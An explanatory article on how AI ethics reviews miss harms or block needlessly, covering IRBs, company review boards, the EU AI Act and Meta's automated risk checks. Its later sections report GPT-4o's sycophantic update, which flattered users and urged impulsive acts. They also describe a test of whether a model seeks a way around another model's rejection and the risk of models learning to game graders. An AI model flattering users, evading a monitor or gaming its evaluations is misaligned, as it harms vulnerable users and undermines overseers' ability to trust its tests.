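# How AI ethics review fails: missed harms, needless blocks, gaming and conflicts of interest

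## What AI ethics review is and the ways it can be wrong

AI ethics review is any process in which a person, board or tool assesses an AI project against ethical standards and can approve it, attach conditions to it, delay it or stop it. Universities review studies involving people before they begin. Technology companies review products before release, and the companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, check each new one for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Part of this practice comes from medicine, where committees have long had to approve research on human subjects. The rest is newer, and companies have written many of their own rules for it.

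A review goes wrong when it passes a project that has a serious ethical problem, or when it stops, delays or weakens one that should have gone ahead. Needless blocks are easy to overlook because a good product that never launched has no users to report its benefits, whereas people tend to complain about a harmful product once they use it.

### Who does the reviewing

The oldest of these bodies is the research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. The federal regulations, set out in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), require every IRB to have at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no tie to the institution. The members read the research proposal and consent forms before a study starts, and progress reports after that. They can approve the study, require changes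 or refuse it. Officials of the institution may still stop an approved study, but they cannot overrule a refusal. An IRB reviews only research on people, and under the regulations it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

Commercial products that get any review at all are reviewed internally. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's staff handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. They also handled more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", Microsoft's term for cases where the AI could seriously affect someone's life, safety or rights. A central Office of Responsible AI works through the sensitive cases with the engineers, so these reviewers see a product from the inside. A council of corporate vice presidents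 from engineering, sales and other parts of the business sits above them, under the company's president and its chief technology officer.

Whether an internal review is binding depends on the company, and sometimes on the manager. Sanna Ali, a communication researcher at Stanford, interviewed 25 tech employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. Stanford HAI's article on the interviews, *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), reports that some ethics teams had no power to require a review, and that managers sometimes turned down their requests to delay a launch. The interviews show that product managers at some companies could ignore an ethics team's advice, but 25 interviews from 2023 or earlier can't establish how common this is today.

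Frontier developers have separate safety groups for their models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reads a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, if the model needs one, a Safeguards Report on the protections around it, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group, although the board of directors may reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document for regulators, refers to the same arrangement. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the graders recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive and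 Responsible Scaling Officer also decided on deployment themselves, then told the board before going ahead. Anthropic has revised its policy since.

Outside advisory boards bring in people who don't work for the company. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) lists ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, data scientists and business leaders as the usual members of company ethics boards, some of which also have external advisers. The German software company SAP has both an external board and an internal committee, according to *SCOR* (2025), a paper on AI governance. The same paper describes an imaginary company whose mixed board can veto a product. But a board has a veto only if the company grants it one. Otherwise, the outsiders see what the company shows them and give advice.

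Third-party auditors examine a system, or a company's claims about it, and report what they find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outside testers of frontier models often got only the final version, shortly before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which staff from four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will work inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months and may explain in public what limits they worked under.

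These assessments have limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. An auditor's report is binding only if a law or contract makes it so. Apollo Research itself concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the exercise "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

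### One project from start to finish

In an invented example, a supermarket chain builds a tool that scores job applications, and store managers interview the top fifth of applicants. The developers trained the tool on ten years of the chain's hiring decisions.

The review starts with *intake*. The team describes the tool, the data behind it, the people it affects and what could go wrong. The rest of the review depends on this description. If the team writes that the tool saves managers time but leaves out the ten years of old decisions behind it, nobody is likely to ask whether managers in those years preferred young applicants.

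The next step is *triage*, which decides whether a project gets a full review, a light one or none. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI project, and software then matches the project to the requirements that apply. One trigger for the company's Sensitive Use review is a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities. A job is a life opportunity on any ordinary reading, so the hiring tool would get a full review under that rule.

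During *examination* the reviewers test what the team told them. They run last year's applications through the tool and compare groups. They might find that 24% of applicants under 50 land in the top fifth, against 13% of older ones, because the tool penalizes old qualifications. The reviewers also ask store managers how they use the scores, because a score that a manager glances at affects applicants differently from one used to reject them automatically. The timing of the review also matters a lot. In the more formal process that Ali heard about, the ethics team reads an impact assessment early in development and, if a sensitive product might treat some groups unfairly, stays with it to the end. Elsewhere, the ethics team was invited so close to launch that there was time for only a few of the necessary fixes.

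The reviewers then reach a *decision*. They could stop the tool or approve it outright, but here they approve it with *conditions*, which are effective only if someone can check whether the team has met them. Any team could claim to have met the condition "address age bias", but a checker can test whether it has met "remove graduation dates, retrain, and bring the gap below three percentage points on applications the team has not seen".

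*Follow-up* means doing that checking and monitoring the tool once managers are using it. Research rules require an IRB to look again at least once a year at studies that needed the full board, with some exceptions, and HHS gives the IRB authority to suspend a study after unexpected serious harm. A supermarket's hiring tool is reviewed again only if the company or some other law requires it.

### The four possible outcomes

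Set the review's verdict against the truth about the project, and every case lands in one of four cells.

| | Project has a serious ethical problem | Project is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Review flags it | True positive (TP): a correct flag | False positive (FP): a needless block |
| Review passes it | False negative (FN): a miss | True negative (TN): a correct pass |

To flag a project here means to stop it, delay it or attach conditions that change it. Two rates follow from counting the cases in each cell:

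Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Sensitivity is the share of truly problematic projects that the review flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable projects that it flags. Judging a board requires both numbers, because a board that flags every project has a perfect sensitivity of 1 but also a false-positive rate of 1, and one that approves every project scores 0 on both.

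OpenAI wants its tests for dangerous capabilities to have high "precision" and high "recall", which is another name for sensitivity. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. Unlike the false-positive rate, precision drops when problematic projects become rarer, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

Extra caution alone usually raises both the rate at which harmful things are blocked and the rate at which harmless things are. Microsoft made an image generator's safety filter stricter to reduce the chance of pictures showing children in worrying situations. The filter then also blocked some harmless pictures, which the company accepted because of the stakes. A review board that simply demands more proof before approving anything faces the same trade-off, unless it also gets better information.

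Real cases fit the table less neatly than the formulas suggest. If the supermarket's reviewers fix the age problem but never notice that the tool also marks down applicants with disabilities, they have flagged the project and still missed a serious problem in it. It is safer to record which problem the reviewers flagged, and to count by problem when a project has several. The result can also be unclear when reviewers are overruled. If a safety group advises against a harmful release and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, the advisers were right, but the company's process as a whole produced a miss. Anyone who quotes an error rate should say whose verdict it describes.

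### Where gaming and conflicts of interest fit

Gaming means changing what reviewers see or measure so that a project passes while the problem remains. For example, the supermarket's developers might get hold of the applications that reviewers plan to use for the retest and tune the tool to them. The age gap would then disappear in the test but persist in the stores. In the table this is a miss, in the same cell as a miss by reviewers who had sound evidence and misread it. It needs a different fix, though, because a more expert board won't help much if the developers control the test data. Ali worried about a milder form of gaming, in which a product team ticks the boxes for steps it was willing to take anyway and ignores those that need real thought.

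A conflict of interest exists when a reviewer, or someone who can overrule the reviewer, gains from a particular verdict. A reviewer with a stake can still reach the right answer, but the conflict makes one kind of mistake more likely, depending on which verdict brings the gain. In the companies Ali studied, the incentives favoured launching immediately, which makes missed harms more likely. But a compliance officer who would lose her job over a scandal and gets no credit for a successful launch benefits from flagging a project, whether or not the flag is deserved. So does a consultant who sells repairs for the problems he finds.

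Some remedies could create this second sort of conflict. A few of Ali's interviewees proposed "ethics champion" bonuses for teams when a product becomes less biased or when someone cancels a seriously flawed one. Such bonuses may well be a sensible counterweight to the pressure to ship, but if the people who judge whether the flaw is serious share in them, they earn money by blocking. Under the IRB regulations, a member with a conflicting interest in a project, whichever outcome it favors, must stay out of its review except to supply information that the board requests.

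### Errors and disagreements about values

This assumes that somebody knows which column a project belongs in, and people often disagree about that. One of the supermarket's reviewers might think the tool is fair if equal shares of older and younger applicants get interviews, while another might think it is fair if equally qualified applicants have the same chance, whatever shares result. When qualifications differ between the groups, the tool generally can't meet both standards. The reviewers could have identical figures and still disagree, and no further test would settle it. Stanford HAI reports that people in the field were still debating what fairness means, how to measure it and how much of it is enough.

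Some of the "errors" that critics find in a review are disputes about values. To help separate these disputes from actual errors, we can ask whether the reviewers would have decided differently if they had known the facts that emerged later.

Suppose the tool launches, and six months later an employee discovers that it marks down people who took years off to raise children. The reviewers didn't know this and would have refused approval had they known. That is a miss, even if nobody could reasonably have found the problem in time, because the test identifies errors without assigning blame. If a newspaper instead attacks the chain because applicants over 50 still get slightly fewer interviews, a gap the reviewers knew about and accepted, the newspaper may be right, but it is disagreeing with the reviewers' standard rather than identifying a miss. The same test applies to blocks. If the board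 had refused the tool for fear that managers would follow the scores blindly, and a trial elsewhere then showed managers constantly overriding them, the board would have to call its refusal a needless block.

Reasons written down at the time of a review are a better guide to the question than answers given after a scandal, when reviewers will be tempted to say they would have stopped it. IRB minutes must record the votes and the basis for requiring changes or refusing a study. OpenAI undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold, which is close to answering the question in advance.

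Conflicts of interest can also make the test unreliable. A reviewer who would have approved the tool regardless of the facts will truthfully answer "no", and a missed harm then looks like a difference of opinion. Reviewers can avoid this problem by asking what someone with no stake in the outcome would have decided under the board's stated standard.

That standard may itself be wrong. Suppose researchers test a persuasive chatbot on consenting volunteers, and a political campaign later uses the findings to mislead voters. Even an IRB that foresaw this would have had to disregard it, because the regulations put the long-range effects of applying research outside its responsibility. By the working test, the IRB made no error. Anyone who thinks it should have refused the study is objecting to the regulations, and better-informed reviewers would not have changed the outcome.

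## Deciding which projects get a full review

Examiners see only the projects that triage sends them, so triage limits how many harmful projects a review can catch. If nobody looks again at the projects it marks as low risk, then

Overall sensitivity = (share of problematic projects sent to full review) × (share of those that the full review flags)

Suppose a company's triage sends 60% of the problematic projects to full review, and the examiners flag 90% of those. The company then catches 54% of all the problematic projects. Even perfect examiners would catch only 60%, because the other 40% never reach them. Those projects are also hard to count later because they have no review files.

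Projects escape full review in roughly three ways. The reviewers may have no authority over the kind of harm involved, the builders may classify their own system as harmless, or a questionnaire may misclassify the project.

### Harms outside the reviewers' remit

In January 2012 Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether moods spread online. Some users saw fewer cheerful posts from their friends, and others saw fewer gloomy ones. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote slightly gloomier ones. Nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part. When the results appeared in a scientific journal in 2014, it emerged that no IRB had reviewed the experiment. A Cornell professor co-wrote the paper, but Cornell's IRB had decided that he was not directly engaged in research on people, because Facebook ran the experiment and he worked only with the results.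 The federal rules did not bind Facebook, a private company.

Unlike that experiment, much AI research has no human subjects. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that most of Stanford's AI research went ahead without IRB review for this reason. They had set up a second board at the university to cover risks the IRB leaves out, namely those to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world.

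The board gets its power from a grant program at a large AI institute at Stanford, which releases no funds until the researchers have completed the review. Bernstein and colleagues tied the review to funding because researchers are usually looking for funding and apply before they have settled on their data and methods. Ethics statements attached to finished papers come too late to influence those choices.

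Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the main risks and how the project's design will address them. The grant program first picks the proposals it would like to fund on merit. At least two faculty members from different fields then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the worrying cases. Some proposals pass with comments. For the others, the researchers have to respond, sometimes more than once, before the board makes its recommendation to the grant program, which makes the final decision.

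In its first year the board handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. That could mean the discussions fixed what was wrong or that the board was lenient, and the first-year figures aren't enough to determine which.

Researchers on one seed project proposed a sensor to detect stress at work. They knew that an oppressive employer could use it for surveillance, but wrote only that they would take privacy seriously. After the panel pressed them, they promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this. The promise is an improvement on the first statement, but it wouldn't bind a company that later sells the sensor without the protections.

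Researchers on 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again, some only if they had to. The people who built the process collected these opinions and did not measure what the researchers would have done without it. A few researchers had applied to the program because of the ethics review. The interviews are a better guide to the review's effects. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made, and one of them had changed the project's main research question. Another six expected the review to affect work that was still at an early stage.

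The most useful finding for triage is that panelists raised an ethical issue missing from the researchers' own statement on 26 of the 35 seed projects. Not all of these issues were serious, since the board passed most of the projects without asking for a response. But the researchers left them out even though they were writing specifically about ethical risks for a panel that controlled their access to funding, which gave them more reason to be thorough than a product team with a launch date has.

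The Stanford board also misses some projects, because it doesn't review those funded from elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie review to another resource that teams want, such as permission to hire.

### Builders who classify their own systems

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, starts from a list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and border control. The provider of a system on the list, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, check its data and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

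Article 6(3) of the Act lets some systems on the list out again. The current wording, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished;
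- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or reliability, is always high-risk.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it is dangerous, but providers should read the conditions narrowly. The supermarket's hiring tool from the earlier example wouldn't qualify, because scoring applicants is more than a narrow procedural task and also amounts to profiling. Having a manager approve each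 score wouldn't change that. Splitting the tool into modules that look harmless individually wouldn't help either, because the Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision as a single system. The chain could probably exempt a program that only spots duplicate applications. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the exemption offers employers limited relief.

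The exemption is fairly narrow if providers apply it honestly and competently. But a vendor might describe its ranking of candidates as "organising applications for the recruiter" and claim the condition for preparatory work. The vendor would be wrong, but it could still launch the system because no authority has to agree beforehand. The provider's description also affects whether a system needs the exemption at all, because a system is on the Annex III list only if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, includes one of the listed uses.

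A revision of the Act in July 2026 kept the exemption but reduced the paperwork. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider that exempts its system must still register it in an EU database, write down its assessment before launch and show that assessment to national authorities on request. The provider must still state which condition it relies on, but it no longer has to add a short summary of its grounds or list the countries where it offers the system. An outsider can now read that a hiring product is "preparatory" but not why. Because the summary was short, dropping it saves providers little work, and it would have helped authorities choose which assessments to request.

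None of this has been tested in practice yet. The European Parliament and Council delayed the rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, with a final version due by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Some systems can also avoid the rules without an exemption, because a system already on the market before the start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in mid-2027 and stays much the same can therefore remain outside them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design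 doesn't change.

New York City has a more basic version of the problem, because it doesn't know which AI tools its own agencies use. Tom DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, audited the city's AI governance in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. As Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes it, the city relies on agencies to report their own tools and has no complete inventory. Some of its risk assessments are voluntary. (Private employers have similar latitude under the city's law on automated hiring tools, which in practice leaves them to judge whether it covers their software.)

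The city had partly implemented all three recommendations from 2023. It had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. According to Smart Cities Dive, it still had to develop requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The city replied that its annual report in March 2026 listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That is some progress, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because nobody knows how many tools there are. For example, if agencies listed 100 tools last year and 150 this year, the true total might be 160 or 600.

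A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to examine the tools and take complaints from the public. Route Fifty found that the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

The city could check agencies' lists against its contracts and software bills. This would miss free tools and AI features that suppliers quietly add to existing software, but it wouldn't depend on agencies recognising their software as AI.

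### Meta's "instant decision"

For years, product teams at Meta could not send a new feature for Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook to users until risk assessors had approved it. Nearly all of the assessors' work was manual. In May 2025 two NPR reporters, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, described internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The new process went like this:

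1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. An AI-driven system returns an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them.
3. The team does the work and verifies, before launch, that it has met the requirements.
4. People review the project only in some cases, for instance if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. The team makes that call.

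At Meta, the product team describes the project, confirms that it has dealt with the risks and decides whether to involve a human reviewer. Meta also judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. This conflict of interest makes missed harms more likely.

Former employees objected on these grounds. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts. He said some of Meta's earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected fewer harms to be prevented before they reached the public. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly turns up problems the company should have taken more seriously.

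Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the system's decisions on projects no human assesses. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. They also suggested that users in the European Union might be less affected, because Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about those users.

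Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and said, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." But he confirmed that Meta uses the questionnaire and gives an instant decision. In his account, people write the rules in advance and software applies them. If the software flags an issue, or if the rules don't cover one, the project goes to a person.

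The two sides are partly discussing different things. In Sherman's account, people control the rules, whereas the former employees wanted someone to look at the particular project. Rules written in advance are probably fine for data deletion, which was Sherman's example, and may well be more reliable than a tired reviewer. They are much less useful for predicting whether a new way of sharing posts will help people harass their classmates. Sherman accepts that some questions need "nuanced discussion" and wants people to handle those. That works only if the projects that raise such questions are recognised, and the questionnaire relies on the team for its information.

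In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the risk organisation that ran the reviews. In a memo reported by Business Insider, Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that with more automation the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas. The cuts also make it harder to expand human review, because Meta would first have to find more reviewers if its audits showed that many more projects needed one.

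In a public account from March 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, scans product proposals, and looks for gaps in the code during development. In most cases, AI makes a first pass and experts check it for accuracy. Protti wants manual processes to be the fallback, much as the 2025 documents described.

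Scanning the code partly answers Krieger's objection, because it can detect data collection that the team forgot to mention, but it won't detect harms that come from how people use the feature. A team that has to correct a pre-filled form may remember more than one that starts with a blank form, or it may just click "confirm".

Protti writes that the new process is more accurate and that the results are clear, but gives no error rates. Meta has not published how often its auditors find that the system passed a project it should have flagged, or how often the system flags a harmless one. It also hasn't published how many automated decisions the auditors check or how they choose them. The error rates of the earlier human reviews are missing too, so outsiders can't compare the two processes. Small error rates matter at this volume. If Meta does 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them,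 a serious mistake in 1% of the automated ones would affect 270 projects.

### Choosing a way to sort

Whoever sets up triage has to decide what happens to a project when nobody acts on it. The project waits if human review is the default, but it launches if review happens only by exception, so a harmful project can get through just because nobody flagged it.

Review by default takes up staff time and delays launches. At two working days each, 30,000 reviews would keep about 270 people busy all year. Meta could pay for that, but a start-up with the same ratio of projects to staff couldn't. Even for Meta, the delay is probably a bigger problem than the expense. Reviewers with too many projects also start to skim. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, argued for automation on roughly these grounds to Allyn and Bond, but added that people still need to check the automated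 systems.

A sensible compromise is to list the kinds of project that require a human review and let software handle the rest. The list could include anything that affects people's jobs, housing or health, and anything aimed at children. Annex III of the EU AI Act works somewhat like this, but builders can exempt their own systems. A company can close that gap by having builders apply to someone else for an exemption.

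Builders should still answer most of the questions, since they know the system best, but they should be asked for facts, and someone else should judge the risk. If the form asks "Is this tool high-risk?", a builder can easily give whichever answer is convenient. It is harder to give a misleading answer to "Can a low score stop someone from getting an interview?", and a false one is easier to prove later. Wording also affects how well-meaning people answer. In early statements to the Stanford board, researchers would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues changed the form to ask what the researchers would do about it.

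Someone with no stake in the launch date should check a share of the answers against other evidence, such as the code, the contract or the sales brochure. For example, if a team calls its tool a filing system but the brochure advertises it as a way to find a store's best candidates, the team's answer is wrong.

Some risky projects will still be missed because the form lacks the relevant question, even when every answer on it is true. To find them, reviewers can fully review a random sample of the projects rated low-risk. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks whatever looks odd will keep missing the same things. Product teams should have no say in the selection, and the reviews have to be as thorough as those for high-risk projects. If delay is a concern, the reviews can take place after launch, although by then a bad system would already be in use.

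A small random check can miss many serious problems. Suppose a company marks 10,000 projects as low risk, reviews 50 of them at random and finds nothing wrong. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 6% of the projects, or some 600, could still have serious problems. It would take about 300 clean reviews to lower that limit to 1%. A small sample is more informative when it does find problems. Three serious problems in 50 would be a good reason to rewrite the screening questions immediately, even though the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

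Of these measures, I expect random reviews to be the best value for an organisation that already sorts projects by questionnaire, because without them it has little idea what the questionnaire misses.

### Signs of bad triage

- Nobody can produce a list of last year's low-risk projects.
- Teams change their answers after seeing the result. An instant decision lets a team try different wordings until one of them avoids a human reviewer. A log of the edits would reveal this, if anyone keeps one.
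- One big project arrives as several small ones, each just below the threshold for a full review.
- The form treats every change to an existing product as minor. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users so much that the company withdrew it within days, was a change to an existing product.
- Complaints keep coming in about projects from the low-risk pile, and the people who write the questions never hear about them.
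- Full reviews hardly ever find anything. The examiners may be weak, but triage may also be sending them piles of harmless work, in which case good projects are waiting in the queue for no reason.

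## Why reviewers miss serious problems in a system they examine

A serious problem can survive a full review for different reasons. There may have been no test for the harm, or a reviewer may have noticed a sign of it that was outweighed by evidence in the project's favour. The reviewers may also have seen the harm plainly and accepted it. Anyone investigating a miss should find out which of these happened, because the fixes differ. A new test won't help if the board already knew about the problem, and making the board braver is no use if nobody on it had a reason to worry.

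OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 without testing it for flattery, and it overrode the doubts of some testers. At Meta, several departments had approved a rulebook, revealed in August 2025, that let chatbots flirt with children. The OpenAI case is better documented, but most of the detail comes from OpenAI itself.

### How OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The update made it sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

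To train a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT's users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

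Before a launch, OpenAI ran four sorts of checks:

- *Offline evaluations* put fixed sets of questions to the model, on subjects such as maths and coding and on its personality. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness.
- *Spot checks*, which staff call "vibe checks", are conversations between the model and experienced model designers, who judge how it behaves in practice.
- *Safety evaluations* could block a launch. Most of them dealt with malicious users seeking harmful help, and some with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. For potential frontier models, OpenAI also looked for dangers such as help with bioweapons.
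- *A/B tests* gave the new model to a small number of users. OpenAI then looked at their thumbs-up clicks, their preferences between paired answers and how they used the model.

OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no launch test for sycophancy.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation). On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

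### No test looked for the harm

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some of the company's researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy. But OpenAI had not made any of this work part of its launch process, so what its staff knew did not affect the decision.

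The tests that could block a launch were mostly designed for bad actors who want something dangerous from the model. In April, the danger came instead from the model's sycophantic answers to ordinary people. OpenAI also admitted it had not focused on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

OpenAI's A/B test shared a bias with the model's training, because thumbs-up clicks had helped to shape the model and were also among the measures used to judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not it has become more helpful. The test could therefore miss harms that nobody had thought of, even though real users can react to anything.

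Small, short trials are also bad at detecting harms that are rare or slow to appear. OpenAI conceded in its first statement about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and act on its bad advice months later.

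Reviewers can miss serious harms because they are rare. Suppose a model's behaviour seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of including nobody who is harmed. If the company then releases the model to 100 million people, the model will seriously harm about 1,000 of them. Even if the trial did include one such person, their rating would hardly change the average satisfaction score.

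The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* recounts that The New York Times identified nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. The count doesn't isolate harm caused by the April update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been getting emails since March about conversations in which users felt understood as never before, so restoring the previous version probably didn't remove the whole problem.

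A lack of clinical expertise may have contributed. The spot checkers were model designers who knew the Model Spec well, but recognising that a user is becoming manic is a clinician's skill. OpenAI later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work reduced the share of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The experts' contribution can't be separated from the rest of the update, but there were evidently many problems left to find.

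OpenAI took the obvious step of adding the missing test. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the model in August 2025, includes a sycophancy score on which the latest GPT-4o got 0.145 and GPT-5's main model got 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

A similar gap appeared elsewhere within three months. In the August card, OpenAI listed emotional dependency as a concern but said it was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. By October the company had built tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania. When it ran them on the 15 August version of GPT-5, only 51% of responses on emotional reliance and 27% of those on mental health were acceptable under OpenAI's policies. The version released on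 3 October scored 98% and 93%.

OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. But they show that in August the company launched a model with a large weakness in an area it had already named as a concern, because it had no finished test for that area.

Since then, the tests have come closer to reproducing long-term use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes simulated conversations about mental health in which the simulated user adapts to the model's replies. Graders check every reply, whereas the older tests covered only the last one. Months of habitual use are still much harder to simulate than a long conversation.

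Each new test takes time to build and run, and it can set off false alarms. A less visible problem arises once developers train on it. OpenAI used its sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the model's launch, calls the reduction in obvious flattery a large improvement but warns that such training can lead to flattery that people don't notice. If similar graders produced the scores during and after training, part of the drop in the sycophancy score from 0.145 to 0.052 shows only that the model learned to score well with the grader.

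Reviewers therefore need some tests that the developers haven't trained on. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote a few after the model's training was complete. One measures whether Astra, after a second AI model rejects a risky action, looks for a way around the rejection. The previous model did so in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. Once someone uses a test to fix the model, it can no longer serve this purpose, so reviewers have to keep writing new ones.

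### Someone saw a sign, but the numbers outweighed it

No list of tests will include a harm that nobody has thought of. Partly for this reason, OpenAI has experts talk to each model, and in April 2025 they nearly caught sycophancy in one. Several people who knew the models well thought something was wrong, but none of the experts explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

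OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though its evaluation results were good and the trial users liked it. It released the update, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The scores were weak evidence against the testers' worry that the model "feels slightly off". The offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy, so they could look good whether or not the model had the problem. In the user trial, sycophancy may even have improved the results. The scores understandably outweighed the worry, because a manager can compare a score with last month's but can't do that with a tester's feeling. Before using a good score to dismiss a warning, a reviewer should ask whether the score would have been noticeably worse if the warning were correct.

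The company promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to stop a launch because of "qualitative signals" even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight, run some "alpha" trials with volunteers before a launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

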